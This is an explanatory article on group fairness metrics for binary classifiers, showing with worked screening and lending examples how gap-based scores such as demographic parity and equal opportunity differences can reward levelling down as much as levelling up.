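# Why fairness metrics that measure only the gap between groups are indifferent to how the gap is closed

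## What group fairness metrics measure

Group fairness metrics compare how a machine-learning model treats different groups of people, usually defined by a legally protected characteristic such as race or sex. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job, fall ill or reoffend. A model that works well on average can work much worse for some people. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) cites an audit of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

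Many proposed metrics reduce a comparison like this to a single number. A gap metric is a fairness score computed only from the difference or ratio between groups' rates, and its best value is a difference of zero or a ratio of one.

### From scores to rates

Most of this work concerns binary classifiers, models that sort each case into one of two classes, positive or negative. The positive class is the one the model looks for, and it may be welcome to the person (a good credit risk) or unwelcome (a likely cancer). The model first gives each person a score, which rises with the estimated likelihood that the person belongs to the positive class. The decision then depends on whether the score is above a cut-off, called the threshold. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use the example of American credit scores, where a lender approves everyone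 whose score is above the threshold. If the lender lowers the threshold, more people who would repay get a loan, and so do more people who would default.

An evaluator judges the decisions by comparing them with labels, which record whether each person was actually positive. Each decision then has one of four outcomes. The table gives invented counts for a model that screens two groups for a disease. Each group has 1,000 members, 100 of whom are ill.

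| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive: ill, and the model flags them | 90 | 70 |
| False negative: ill, and the model misses them | 10 | 30 |
| False positive: healthy, but the model flags them | 90 | 50 |
| True negative: healthy, and the model clears them | 810 | 850 |

Four rates follow from these counts.

- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, rightly or wrongly. The model flags 180 people in A (18%) and 120 in B (12%).
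- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of a group's truly positive cases that the model misses: 10 of 100 in A (10%) and 30 of 100 in B (30%). It equals one minus recall, also called the true positive rate, which is the share of those cases that the model catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model wrongly flags: 90 of 900 in A (10%) and 50 of 900 in B (5.6%).
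- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct: 90% in A and 92% in B.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, is misleading here. The model is more accurate for B than for A, although it misses three times as many of B's patients. Because nine-tenths of each group is healthy, the reduction in false alarms for B outweighs the additional missed cases. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) give the extreme example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people, for which a program that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate.

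### The formulas

Demographic parity is the condition that all groups have the same selection rate. The demographic parity difference measures how far a model is from meeting it:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)| = |0.18 − 0.12| = 0.06

Ŷ is the model's decision, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. P(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the share of members of A who receive a positive decision, and the outer bars denote absolute value. The formula does not use the label.

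It does enter the false negative rate difference, where Y stands for the label:

|P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, B)| = |0.10 − 0.30| = 0.20

Hardt and colleagues used the term "equal opportunity" for the condition that groups have equal true positive rates. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so a false negative rate difference of 0.20 is also an equal opportunity difference of 0.20, though the sign may differ. IBM's toolkit AIF360 subtracts the privileged group's true positive rate from the unprivileged group's and keeps the sign, so its users can see which group has the higher rate, which the absolute difference does not show.

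With more than two groups, the gap is usually the largest rate minus the smallest, which is how the open-source toolkit Fairlearn computes the demographic parity difference. In a worked example on synthetic hiring data in Hilde Weerts's course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model selects 22.6% of the men, 14.9% of the women and 10.8% of the non-binary applicants, so the difference is 0.12. Weerts cautions that this number does not show which groups differ or what their selection rates are. The rates of any groups in between also don't affect it. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) applies the same rule to a face recognition model's errors across four test groups. Their false negative rates were 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, so the gap is three points, and it would still be three points if the two middle groups both rose to 6%.

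Other metrics use the ratio between groups' rates instead of the difference. Fairlearn defines the demographic parity ratio as the smallest selection rate divided by the largest, so a value of 1 means parity. In the screening example it is 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions when rates are low. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of a model that wrongly labels 2% of Black people and 1% of white people as likely to reoffend. The difference is 0.01, which looks negligible, but the ratio is 0.5 because Black people are twice as likely to be wrongly labeled. They prove that one minus the ratio equals the difference divided by the larger of the two rates. A limit on the ratio therefore also limits the difference, but the ratio can be far from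 1 even when the difference is small.

They recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. In practice, the choice seems to owe more to habit. When they asked five research teams why they had used the difference in training, all five said that earlier papers had done so. But the ratio depends on whether one compares missed cases or caught cases. In the screening example, the difference between the two groups' rates is 0.20 either way, while the ratio is 0.33 for missed cases and 0.78 for caught cases, although both describe the same decisions.

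### What each gap can detect

The choice between the false negative rate difference and the demographic parity difference depends mostly on whether one trusts the labels. A blood test can establish whether a patient has a disease, but past hiring decisions, as Makhlouf and colleagues note, record the judgement of the managers who made them. If those managers regularly turned down good female applicants, a model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would repeat their bias, yet its false negative rate would be zero for both men and women, and so would the difference. The demographic parity difference would reveal the pattern, because it compares selection rates and ignores the labels.

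The main argument for demographic parity is that the labels may be unreliable. Makhlouf and colleagues give the example of tools that predict reoffending from arrest records. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there, which inflates the apparent crime rate. According to Fairlearn's guide *Common fairness metrics*, demographic parity makes sense when the data misrepresent the world, or when they represent it correctly but the world itself is unjust. Otherwise, a gap in selection rates may mean little. For example, if a disease is twice as common in one group, a good screening model should flag more people in that group.

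Hardt and colleagues point out that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that is truly positive, because a model that is right about everyone selects the groups at different rates. They also object that parity does not ensure fair treatment, because an employer can satisfy it by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues had already described how someone might do this on purpose, choosing unqualified members of a group to build a case against hiring from that group later. Makhlouf and colleagues show that unfair selection under parity can also happen unintentionally. In their example, an employer accepts 60% of the men and 60% of the women, so the demographic parity difference is zero, but still rejects half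 of the qualified women.

The false negative rate difference avoids these problems, provided that the labels are sound. Hardt and colleagues wanted people who would repay a loan to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group, and a perfect predictor always meets that standard. The metric suits cases where the serious harm comes from being missed. In cancer screening, Mittelstadt and colleagues note, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary check or scan, while a missed case leaves a cancer undiagnosed or untreated. In lending and hiring, too, a false negative harms the person wrongly rejected.

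When a positive decision harms the person, as when a model picks employees to dismiss, the false positive rate matters more, and the difference in false negative rates gives no information about it. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the model rejects half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men, so the gap in false negative rates is zero. It also hires 94 of the 95 unqualified men and rejects the only unqualified woman. Equalised odds is a stricter criterion that requires groups to have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, and Fairlearn scores it by the larger of the two gaps.

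### Three uses of the same number

Developers and auditors use gap metrics for three different jobs, and a metric can be good at one and bad at another.

The most modest use of a gap metric is as a warning sign. An auditor who finds a false negative rate difference of 0.20 has a reason to look at each group's results and ask what went wrong. An early example in American employment regulation is the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as initial evidence of discrimination. As Fairlearn's guide stresses, a court must still examine the case and find a causal link, and the rule is not valid outside its legal setting, though machine-learning papers often use it as a pass mark. Mittelstadt and colleagues, who severely criticize gap metrics, do not object to their use as diagnostics.

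A developer can also build the metric into training as a constraint. The instruction to the training algorithm is then to find the most accurate model for which

|FNR of A − FNR of B| ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance that the developer sets, say 0.02. Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, call this in-processing, as opposed to pre-processing, which alters the training data, and post-processing, which alters the decisions of a finished model. Hardt and colleagues took the last route and set different thresholds for different groups. All of these methods change what happens to people, which a warning sign does not, and the formula leaves open which group's rate should move, and in which direction. Fairlearn's guide advises caution about demographic parity in this role because the selection rate is such a coarse summary of what a model does.

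Group fairness metrics are also used to choose between models. A team may train dozens of candidates and keep the one with the best combination of accuracy and gap. Researchers compare fairness methods similarly, by the accuracy each reaches at a given gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues see serious ethical and legal problems with this practice, partly because published comparisons tend to report the difference between the two groups' rates instead of the rates themselves. A reader cannot tell from the difference alone whom the chosen model helped or harmed.

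### Ways of closing a gap

Three terms describe how a change of model affects the groups. A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and none worse off. Levelling up reduces a gap by improving the worse-off group's results without worsening the other's. In the screening example, this could mean catching 20 more of B's cases and no fewer of A's. Levelling down reduces a gap by worsening the better-off group's results when this is not needed to help the worse-off group, and in the extreme case it makes every group worse off. A model that missed 20 more of A's cases while B's results stayed the same would be levelling down.

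"Better-off" and "worse-off" here describe how a group fares on a given rate under a given model, not its standing in society. In the table, group B is worse off by its false negative rate and better off by its false positive rate. Improving one rate can also worsen another. If the clinic lowers B's threshold to catch more of B's cases, it will normally send more of B's healthy members for unnecessary tests. Whether B is better off overall depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

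Mittelstadt and colleagues reserve the term levelling down for losses that have no causal connection with the other group's gain. A health authority that can pay for only a fixed number of scans may have to call fewer people from group A in order to call more from group B. This is not levelling down, because B receives the scans that A loses. If the authority has scans to spare and the model still misses more of A's cancers, the loss is levelling down because it does not improve the health of anyone in B.

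## Why a gap score cannot tell improvement from harm

Suppose a clinic can choose among six screening models. It tests each on the same 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B, with 100 ill people in each group. The model called Start is the one from the previous section, which misses 10% of A's cases and 30% of B's. Assume for now that all six raise the same number of false alarms, so they differ only in the cases they miss.

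| Model | FNR in A | FNR in B | Gap | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 40 |
| Up | 10% | 10% | 0 | 20 |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| Down | 30% | 30% | 0 | 60 |
| Both Worse | 40% | 40% | 0 | 80 |
| Wide | 2% | 25% | 23 points | 27 |

Four of the models have a perfect gap of zero, but they miss from 20 to 80 patients in total. Compared with Start, Up finds 20 more patients in B and the same number in A. Middle finds ten more in B and ten fewer in A. Down finds the same number in B and 20 fewer in A, while Both Worse finds ten fewer in B and 30 fewer in A. A gap of zero therefore does not show whether the clinic now finds 20 more patients than before or 40 fewer.

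Wide misses eight fewer people than Start in A and five fewer in B, so both groups do better with it. But its gap is three points larger, because A improved more than B. A team that chose the option with the smaller gap would keep Start, and 13 more people would go undiagnosed than with Wide.

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, define accuracy and fairness separately. One algorithm is more accurate than another if both groups' errors are lower, and fairer if the absolute difference between those errors is smaller. By these definitions, Wide is more accurate than Start but less fair. The paper also describes three idealised designers. A Utilitarian minimises the total error, a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) minimises the larger of the two groups' errors, and an Egalitarian minimises the difference between them. The Utilitarian and the Rawlsian would both pick Up from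 the table, but the Egalitarian would have no reason to prefer Up to Both Worse.

### The general argument

None of this depends on the particular numbers. Write a and b for the two groups' error rates. If a change adds the same amount c to both, the gap stays where it was:

|(a + c) − (b + c)| = |a − b|

A model that misses 10% and 30% of cases therefore has the same gap as one that misses 60% and 80%.

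Two steps turn this tie into a wrong ranking. Lowering both of Start's rates by five points gives 5% and 25% and leaves the gap at 20. Lowering A's rate by another three points gives Wide, which is better than Start for both groups but has a larger gap. The same steps work from any pair of rates, as long as both groups have errors left to remove. So any score that depends only on the gap, and improves as the gap narrows, must rank some model above another that is better for every group. Squaring the gap or averaging the gaps between many pairs of groups does not help, because the score still depends only on gaps.

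Any gap can also be closed by making both groups worse off, as long as the worse-off group's error rate is below 100%. Raising both groups' error rates to the same level, just above that rate, brings the gap to zero.

This claim is about possible rates, and a developer might never meet such a pair of models. But Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, showed that trained classifiers can behave in the same way. They studied how lowering the permitted gap for a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary, changes the share of each group that receives the positive decision. They assumed that this decision was a benefit. In training, they limited a proxy for the gap that is easier to optimise.

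Over some ranges, a stricter limit on the gap changed nobody's decision, although the classifier counted as fairer. Over other ranges, it could leave both groups with fewer positive decisions. Hu and Chen conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the classifier with the stricter limit violates the Pareto principle, the rule in welfare economics that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the decision-maker should too.

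Sometimes a designer has no better way to narrow a gap than to make both groups worse off. Suppose a hospital keeps more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. Even the algorithm that works best for the poor may then make more errors on them than on the rich. Liang and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed, and show that a designer who cares enough about equality may then have a reason to accept higher errors for both groups. If each group instead has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that suits it best, fairness can never justify raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap, because another available algorithm has lower errors for both groups and a smaller gap. The hospital cannot tell from the gap which of these situations it is in.

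Researchers who measure health inequality had encountered this problem earlier. In *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*, Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013) considered how American regulators might judge the effect of pollution rules on poor and minority communities. They warned that inequality measures alone could support an argument for exposing richer or non-minority groups to more pollution. They advised considering the size of the health benefits together with their distribution.

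### Constant and random models

A clinic can reach a gap of zero without looking at its patients. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) that constant and random classifiers satisfy both equal opportunity and equalised odds perfectly. The table applies three such rules to the clinic's 2,000 people, and under each rule the rates are the same in both groups, apart from chance variation in the coin tosses.

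| Rule | Selection rate | FNR | False positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 200 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1,800 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | about 100 | about 900 |

Every gap is zero, including the gaps in false positive rates that equalised odds adds. A perfect model, which flagged all 200 patients and nobody else, would also have gaps of zero. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the definitions, which they call underspecified. Demographic parity holds whenever all groups receive positive decisions at the same rate, whether that rate is zero, 100% or anything in between. Equal opportunity likewise requires groups to have the same recall but doesn't specify how high it should be.

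Poor results can limit the gap even when a model is less extreme than this. If two groups have equally many ill members, a model that misses 95% of cases cannot have a gap of more than ten points, since the most unequal split is 90% in one group and 100% in the other. A model that misses 20% of cases can have a gap of 40 points. *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) makes a similar observation about inequalities between rich and poor in 43 developing countries: the values that a measure of inequality can take depend on the overall level of the outcome.

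Gaps in accuracy have the same weakness. In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) constructed artificial data with two groups. The best classifier that was equally accurate for both groups was right 60% of the time. Another was right 71% of the time for one group and 63% for the other, which is better for both but leaves a gap of eight points. In a second example, with four groups, no threshold could classify two of the groups better than chance, while results for the other two improved as the threshold rose. They measured inequality by adding up how far each group's performance was from the overall figure. This total was lowest when the classifier did no better than chance for any of the four groups.

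### Differences and ratios

Up, Middle, Down and Both Worse have equal rates in both groups, so they also score a perfect 1 on any ratio. Ratios fail in the same basic way as differences, but the changes that leave them unaffected are different. Multiplying both rates by the same factor doesn't change their ratio, since ka / kb = a / b. The table shows how four changes to Start affect the ratio, calculated as the smaller error rate divided by the larger.

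| Change | Error rates | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10%, 30% | 20 points | 0.33 |
| Halve both rates | 5%, 15% | 10 points | 0.33 |
| Double both rates | 20%, 60% | 40 points | 0.33 |
| Subtract 5 points from both | 5%, 25% | 20 points | 0.20 |
| Add 30 points to both | 40%, 60% | 20 points | 0.67 |

The last row is the worrying one. The ratio has moved halfway to a perfect score, and the clinic misses 60 more patients.

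Using success rates instead of error rates removes this fault. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) discusses differential fairness, a metric based on the logarithm of the ratio between the best and worst groups' results. According to the paper, earlier researchers who extended the metric to false positive rates overlooked that a higher rate is a worse result, so harming every group improved the score. The paper therefore writes every rate so that higher is better. But a ratio of success rates can still rank the worse model as fairer. In the paper's example, one model has a recall of 0.50 for its worst group and 0.60 for its best, and another has 0.65 and 0.95. The ratios of worst to best are 0.83 and 0.68, so the first model counts as fairer although the second is better for both groups.

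Ratios of errors and ratios of successes can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a weak model has a recall of 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other, and a strong model has 0.8 and 0.9. The strong model has the smaller gap when we compare the groups by the ratio of their recalls (1.125 versus 2), but the weak model has the smaller gap when we use the ratio of their miss rates (also 1.125 versus 2).

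| Model | Recall | Difference | Ratio of recalls | Ratio of miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Strong | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who compares groups by the ratio of their recalls will prefer the strong model, and one who uses the ratio of their miss rates will prefer the weak one, even though the absolute difference between groups is the same for both models. *Race and Mortality Revisited* describes this pattern in cancer statistics. As survival improves, relative differences in survival tend to shrink while relative differences in mortality tend to grow, yet studies often treat the two measures as interchangeable.

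Specialists disagree about whether to measure gaps as ratios or differences. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, defends ratios partly because differences look negligible when rates are low, as in the reoffending example, and partly because a limit on the difference does not guarantee compliance with the four-fifths rule. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends differences because ratios are very sensitive to imbalances in the data and easy to misread. Than also concedes that when two groups' error rates approach zero at different speeds, the ratio can grow without limit even as the difference vanishes. To address this, Than proposes a floor for the denominator, below which relative comparisons no longer count in full.

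Another of Than's arguments for ratios is harder to accept. When both groups improve by different proportions, the difference can shrink while the relative gap widens, which Than sees as hiding inequality. Suppose that Start's error rates fall from 10% and 30% to 2% and 15%. The difference drops from 20 points to 13, while the ratio worsens from 0.33 to 0.13. Both groups are much better off, so here the ratio is misleading. The difference is misleading for Wide, so switching between the two measures only changes which improvements look like harm.

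### Selection rates

A lower error rate is better, but demographic parity compares selection rates, which are not error rates. Zietlow and colleagues set demographic parity apart from accuracy-based measures for this reason. Whether a higher selection rate is better depends on the decision. Hu and Chen treat a positive decision as a benefit, which suits a loan. Than, who writes many fairness metrics in a single notation for costs, treats a positive decision as a cost, which would suit a tax audit. The demographic parity difference is the same number either way, so we can't tell which group is better off without knowing what the decision is. If group A's selection rate falls from 18% to match group B's 12%, group A loses if the decision is a loan and gains if it is an audit.

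Because the formula doesn't use the labels, a higher selection rate may also fail to benefit a group even when selection is meant to help. If the clinic flags 60 more people in B, all of them healthy, the demographic parity difference falls from 0.06 to zero, but the clinic still misses 30 sick people in B.

A selection rate also does not measure how much each person receives. In *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, Pichler (2025) imagines two groups of loan applicants who are alike except that one group asks for twice as much credit on average. If the lender approves both groups at the same rate, demographic parity holds, but one group still receives far less money.

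A gap of zero may also disappear when the threshold changes. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four people, two in each group. The model's scores are 0.35 and 0.55 in the first group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the second. With a threshold of 0.5, it selects one person from each group, so the gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, it selects only one person, from the second group.

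When selection is clearly a benefit, levelling down has its usual meaning. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines a legal settlement about how Meta delivers ads for opportunities. Meta could satisfy the settlement's measures by reducing access to those opportunities, because the measures did not prevent total ad views from falling.

### Overall accuracy as a safeguard

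Most papers on fairness methods report the gap alongside the model's overall accuracy, as Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge. This practice partly defends gap metrics, because a model that harms people for no reason should have low accuracy. A coin toss, for example, is right only half the time. But Zietlow and colleagues object that researchers read lower accuracy with a smaller gap as a successful trade-off, when every group may be worse off.

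Accuracy is a poor safeguard partly because it is an average weighted by group size:

overall accuracy = (A's share of people × A's accuracy) + (B's share of people × B's accuracy)

Suppose a larger clinic screens 10,000 people, 200 in group A and 9,800 in group B, and a tenth of each group is ill. Its model misses 10% of A's cases (2 of 20) and 30% of B's (294 of 980). The clinic replaces it with a model that misses 30% of A's cases and is otherwise identical. The gap in miss rates falls from 20 points to zero, but the number of undiagnosed people in A rises from 2 to 6. Overall accuracy drops by 0.04 percentage points, so a paper that rounds accuracy to a tenth of a point might show no change.

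The problem grows with the number of groups. Maheshwari and colleagues study combinations of characteristics, such as three genders, two races and two age bands, which make 12 groups, and each additional characteristic multiplies that number. With so many groups, most people belong to neither the best-off nor the worst-off group, so a developer can lower the results of those two groups with little effect on the overall result.

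Accuracy also gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight. In the original clinic of 2,000 people, Start misses 40 cases and raises 140 false alarms, so it makes 180 errors and has an accuracy of 91%. The rule that clears everyone makes 200 errors, all of them missed cases, and has an accuracy of 90%. Switching to this rule looks worthwhile on these measures because it eliminates a gap of 20 points and lowers accuracy by only one point, but the clinic then finds none of the 200 cases.

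Down can also look better than Up if the number of false alarms varies. Suppose Up raises 60 more false alarms than Start to catch its 20 additional cases. It then makes 220 errors, and its accuracy is 89%. If Down raises 20 fewer false alarms than Start, it makes 180 errors and keeps Start's accuracy of 91%. Both have a gap of zero, so an evaluator who saw only the gap and the accuracy would choose Down, which misses three times as many patients as Up.

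The overall false negative rate would be a better figure to report alongside the gap than accuracy. Start misses 20% of all cases and has a gap of 20 points in A's favour. A reader who knows that the groups have equally many ill members can work out that A's rate is 10% and B's is 30%. With three or more groups, however, the overall rate and the gap don't determine each group's rate. Since the evaluator has to calculate every group's rate to find the gap, they could simply report them all.

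## Why fairness methods often lower one group's results

Up, Middle, Down and Both Worse all have a gap of zero, so requiring a zero gap does not determine which of them a clinic ends up with. That depends on what else the fairness method optimises, usually accuracy, and on what the model can learn and use. The most accurate model with equal rates is rarely Up.

### The cheapest way to equal rates

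Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out what the best decision rule looks like under several fairness requirements. Their example is the decision whether to detain a defendant before trial. Detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime has a benefit of 1, and detaining anyone has a cost c, somewhere between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that a defendant would commit such a crime, the expected value of detaining them is p − c, and the value of a whole decision rule is

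utility = average of d × (p − c)

where d is 1 for a person the court detains and 0 for a person it releases.

Without a fairness requirement, the court should detain everyone whose p is at least c, regardless of group. If it must detain the same share of each group, then whatever that share is, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest people in each group, which means a separate threshold for each. It might detain members of one group at a risk of 10% and members of the other only at 20%.

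Separate thresholds are also best when the groups must have equal false positive rates. A rule that does not follow a threshold within some group detains some lower-risk members of that group and releases some higher-risk ones. The court could release a few of the lower-risk detainees and detain a larger number of the higher-risk people without changing the false positive rate, because a lower-risk detainee is more likely to be a false positive. It would then detain more people with the same number of false positives, and so prevent more crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues add that threshold rules remain best if the rates may differ slightly. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) notes that requiring equal false negative rates, as in the clinic example, leads to the same kind of rule.

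If the clinic has a separate threshold for each group, raising A's doesn't change who it flags in B. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) expresses the total loss as the sum of each group's loss multiplied by its share of the population, where each group's loss depends only on its own threshold. Without a fairness requirement, the clinic can therefore find the best threshold for each group separately. To close a gap, it must move at least one threshold away from its best value, and it can choose which.

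Moving the threshold slightly does little harm. Suppose the clinic flags anyone whose probability of illness is at least 20%, the point where a test's expected benefit equals its cost. If finding a case is worth 1, raising the threshold to 21% excludes people whose tests had a net value between 0 and 0.01 each, or 0.005 on average. Raising it to 22% excludes about twice as many people, whose tests had an average net value of 0.01. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the total loss, provided that people's probabilities are evenly distributed near the threshold. The loss grows the same way when the threshold is lowered, but it comes from unnecessary tests instead of missed cases.

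Start misses 10% of A's cases and 30% of B's. Let a be the rise in A's false negative rate and b the fall in B's, both in percentage points, so that a + b must equal 20. If the groups are the same size and the cost grows with the square of the shift, the total cost is proportional to

½a² + ½b²

The total is 200 whether B or A moves all the way. If each moves by ten points, it is 100, the lowest of any split. This split gives Middle, which misses 20% of cases in each group. Compared with Start, the clinic finds ten more patients in B and ten fewer in A, and missing those ten in A does nothing for B. By the earlier definition, the change in A is levelling down.

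The earlier comparison of the six models held false alarms fixed, but here they vary with the thresholds. To close the gap by catching 20 more cases in B, the clinic must lower B's threshold a long way, which sends many healthy people for tests.

Real losses won't be exactly quadratic, but the correction is split between the groups for a more general reason. Changing the decisions closest to a threshold adds almost no loss, and each decision further away adds more. Once B's threshold has moved some distance, the next step in B adds more loss than the first step in A, so the solution with the least total loss lowers A's results at least a little.

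When the groups differ in size, the smaller one moves further. If A makes up a share w of the population and B the rest, the loss is wa² + (1 − w)b², which is lowest when wa = (1 − w)b.

| A's share of people | Rise in A's FNR | Fall in B's FNR | Final FNR in both | Lowest cost | Cost of moving only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 20% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 2 points | 18 points | 12% | 36 | 40 |
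| 10% | 18 points | 2 points | 28% | 36 | 360 |

When the better-off group is a large majority, the most accurate solution is close to levelling up, and levelling up fully increases the loss of accuracy by only a ninth. Zietlow and colleagues observe that the better-off group is often the larger one, which favours levelling up. When the better-off group is a small minority, the most accurate solution is close to Down, and levelling up loses ten times as much accuracy. The last two rows have the same gap and the same loss of accuracy, so an evaluator who saw only those two figures could not tell a clinic that misses 12% of cases from one that misses 28%.

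*Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) gives a formula for demographic parity that does not rely on the square. The best rule shifts each group's threshold by an amount inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. If one group makes up a tenth of the population and the other makes up the rest, the smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far. For equal opportunity, the correction depends instead on how many truly positive people each group has.

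### When positive decisions are scarce

So far the clinic could flag as many people as it liked. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) treats positive decisions as a resource and caps the share of people who can receive one. At the start, the clinic flags 300 people, 180 in A and 120 in B. If it has exactly 300 follow-up appointments, each additional one for B has to come from A.

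The paper proves that, under such a cap, minimizing the worst-off group's harm leads to equal harm for every group. The clinic should fill every appointment, since any spare one could go to the worst-off group. If another group were still better off, the clinic could move one of its appointments to the worst-off group and reduce the largest harm further. It can keep doing this until every group's harm is equal. The proof assumes that a group's harm falls steadily as more of its members are selected, which is reasonable for missed cases.

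Suppose that moving 30 appointments from A to B finds ten more cases in B and ten fewer in A. The false negative rates are the same as in Middle, but A's loss now makes B's gain possible, so this isn't levelling down. The clinic would be levelling down if it gave each group 120 appointments and left 60 unused. Goethals and colleagues count deliberately unused resources as a form of levelling down. Whether a pair of error rates is defensible or wasteful can therefore depend on how many appointments the clinic has.

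A clinic could also add appointments and give them all to B, which the paper describes as a common political solution because it is often easier than taking something from the better-off group. Under demographic parity, the number needed is easy to calculate. Raising B's selection rate from 12% to 18% takes 60 more appointments. Under equal opportunity, the number may not be so easy to calculate, and if some of B's patients have very low scores, the clinic may have to flag everyone in B to match A's recall. Levelling up precision, the share of flagged people who are truly positive, may be impossible.

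Many fairness methods don't let the user set how many people receive a positive decision. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) applied several of them to a dataset of American incomes in which 23.9% of people are truly positive. One method gave a positive decision to 0.5% of people and another to 39.3%. If a clinic had planned appointments for 23.9% of people, the first method would leave almost all of them unused, and the second would require far more than the clinic had. Comparing the accuracy of two such models mixes the effect of how many people are selected with the effect of which people are selected.

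*Reranking Individuals* identifies another possible source of needless loss. Many methods change both the thresholds and how a model ranks people within a group. Reranking can help if the original scores are biased within the group, for example if they underrate its older members. If the scores already rank each group's members correctly, group-specific thresholds are the best solution for demographic parity and equal opportunity. Reranking then has no practical justification and can put weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones within both groups.

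### Rules that favour the less likely cases

All the rules so far select people whose probabilities are above a threshold. An upper-bound threshold instead selects people below it and rejects those with the highest probabilities. Baumann and colleagues found that such a rule can be best for the decision-maker when the groups must have either equal precision or equal false omission rates (the share of rejected people who are truly positive).

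Wilms and Heitz (2026) show in *Fairness vs Performance* that upper-bound thresholds can arise much more widely. They judge every possible decision rule by its value to the decision-maker and by a fairness score based on the groups' average benefits. If a rule cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, it must set a threshold for each group, which may be a lower or an upper bound. An upper bound can be optimal when selection helps some people and harms others, but only lower bounds can be optimal when selection is worth the same to everyone, as demographic parity assumes.

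The example has two artificial groups, and its numbers could describe a treatment with severe side effects. Treatment is worth +1 to an ill person and −1 to a healthy one, so someone with probability p of being ill has an expected benefit of 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below 50%. The provider gains 1 for each ill person it treats and loses 0.5 for each healthy one. Without constraints, it would treat everyone whose probability of being ill is above one-third.

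The provider then has to narrow the gap between the groups' average benefits while losing as little as possible itself. At one point, the best rule treats everyone in the second group but only those members of the first whose probability of illness is above 42%. This spares some members of the first group a treatment that would probably harm them, but it also treats members of the second group whom it is even more likely to harm. To narrow the gap further, the best rule starts refusing treatment to the members of the second group who are most likely to be ill. Each of these steps reduces the benefit to the second group, which is better off, without helping the first. Yet when the gap reaches zero, this rule is worth considerably more to the provider than the best pair of ordinary thresholds.

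The result does not affect demographic parity and equal opportunity, the two metrics used most in this account, because the best rules for both have lower bounds. It matters for metrics that try to measure benefit more realistically. Such metrics do not prevent levelling down if their scores still depend only on the difference between groups, and here the added realism makes the preferred form of levelling down stranger.

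### Models that cannot use group membership

A clinic can set separate thresholds only if it may take group membership into account. Yang and colleagues compare attribute-aware models, which may use group membership, with attribute-blind models, which use only a person's other features. They assume that the model has access to the true probabilities and is the best one that meets the fairness requirement, so their results reflect the requirement itself and exclude errors due to limited data or poor training.

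Under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates, a group-aware model lowers the better-off group's rate or leaves it unchanged, and raises the worse-off group's rate or leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues assume that a positive decision is a benefit. Tightening the tolerance can only push the rates further in those directions. An ideal group-aware model could therefore turn Start into Middle, but never into Both Worse.

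To select more members of the worse-off group, the model must accept people who are less likely to be qualified, so the precision of its decisions falls in that group and rises in the other. In lending, this means more of the worse-off group's borrowers default, which damages their credit records and can make the whole group look riskier.

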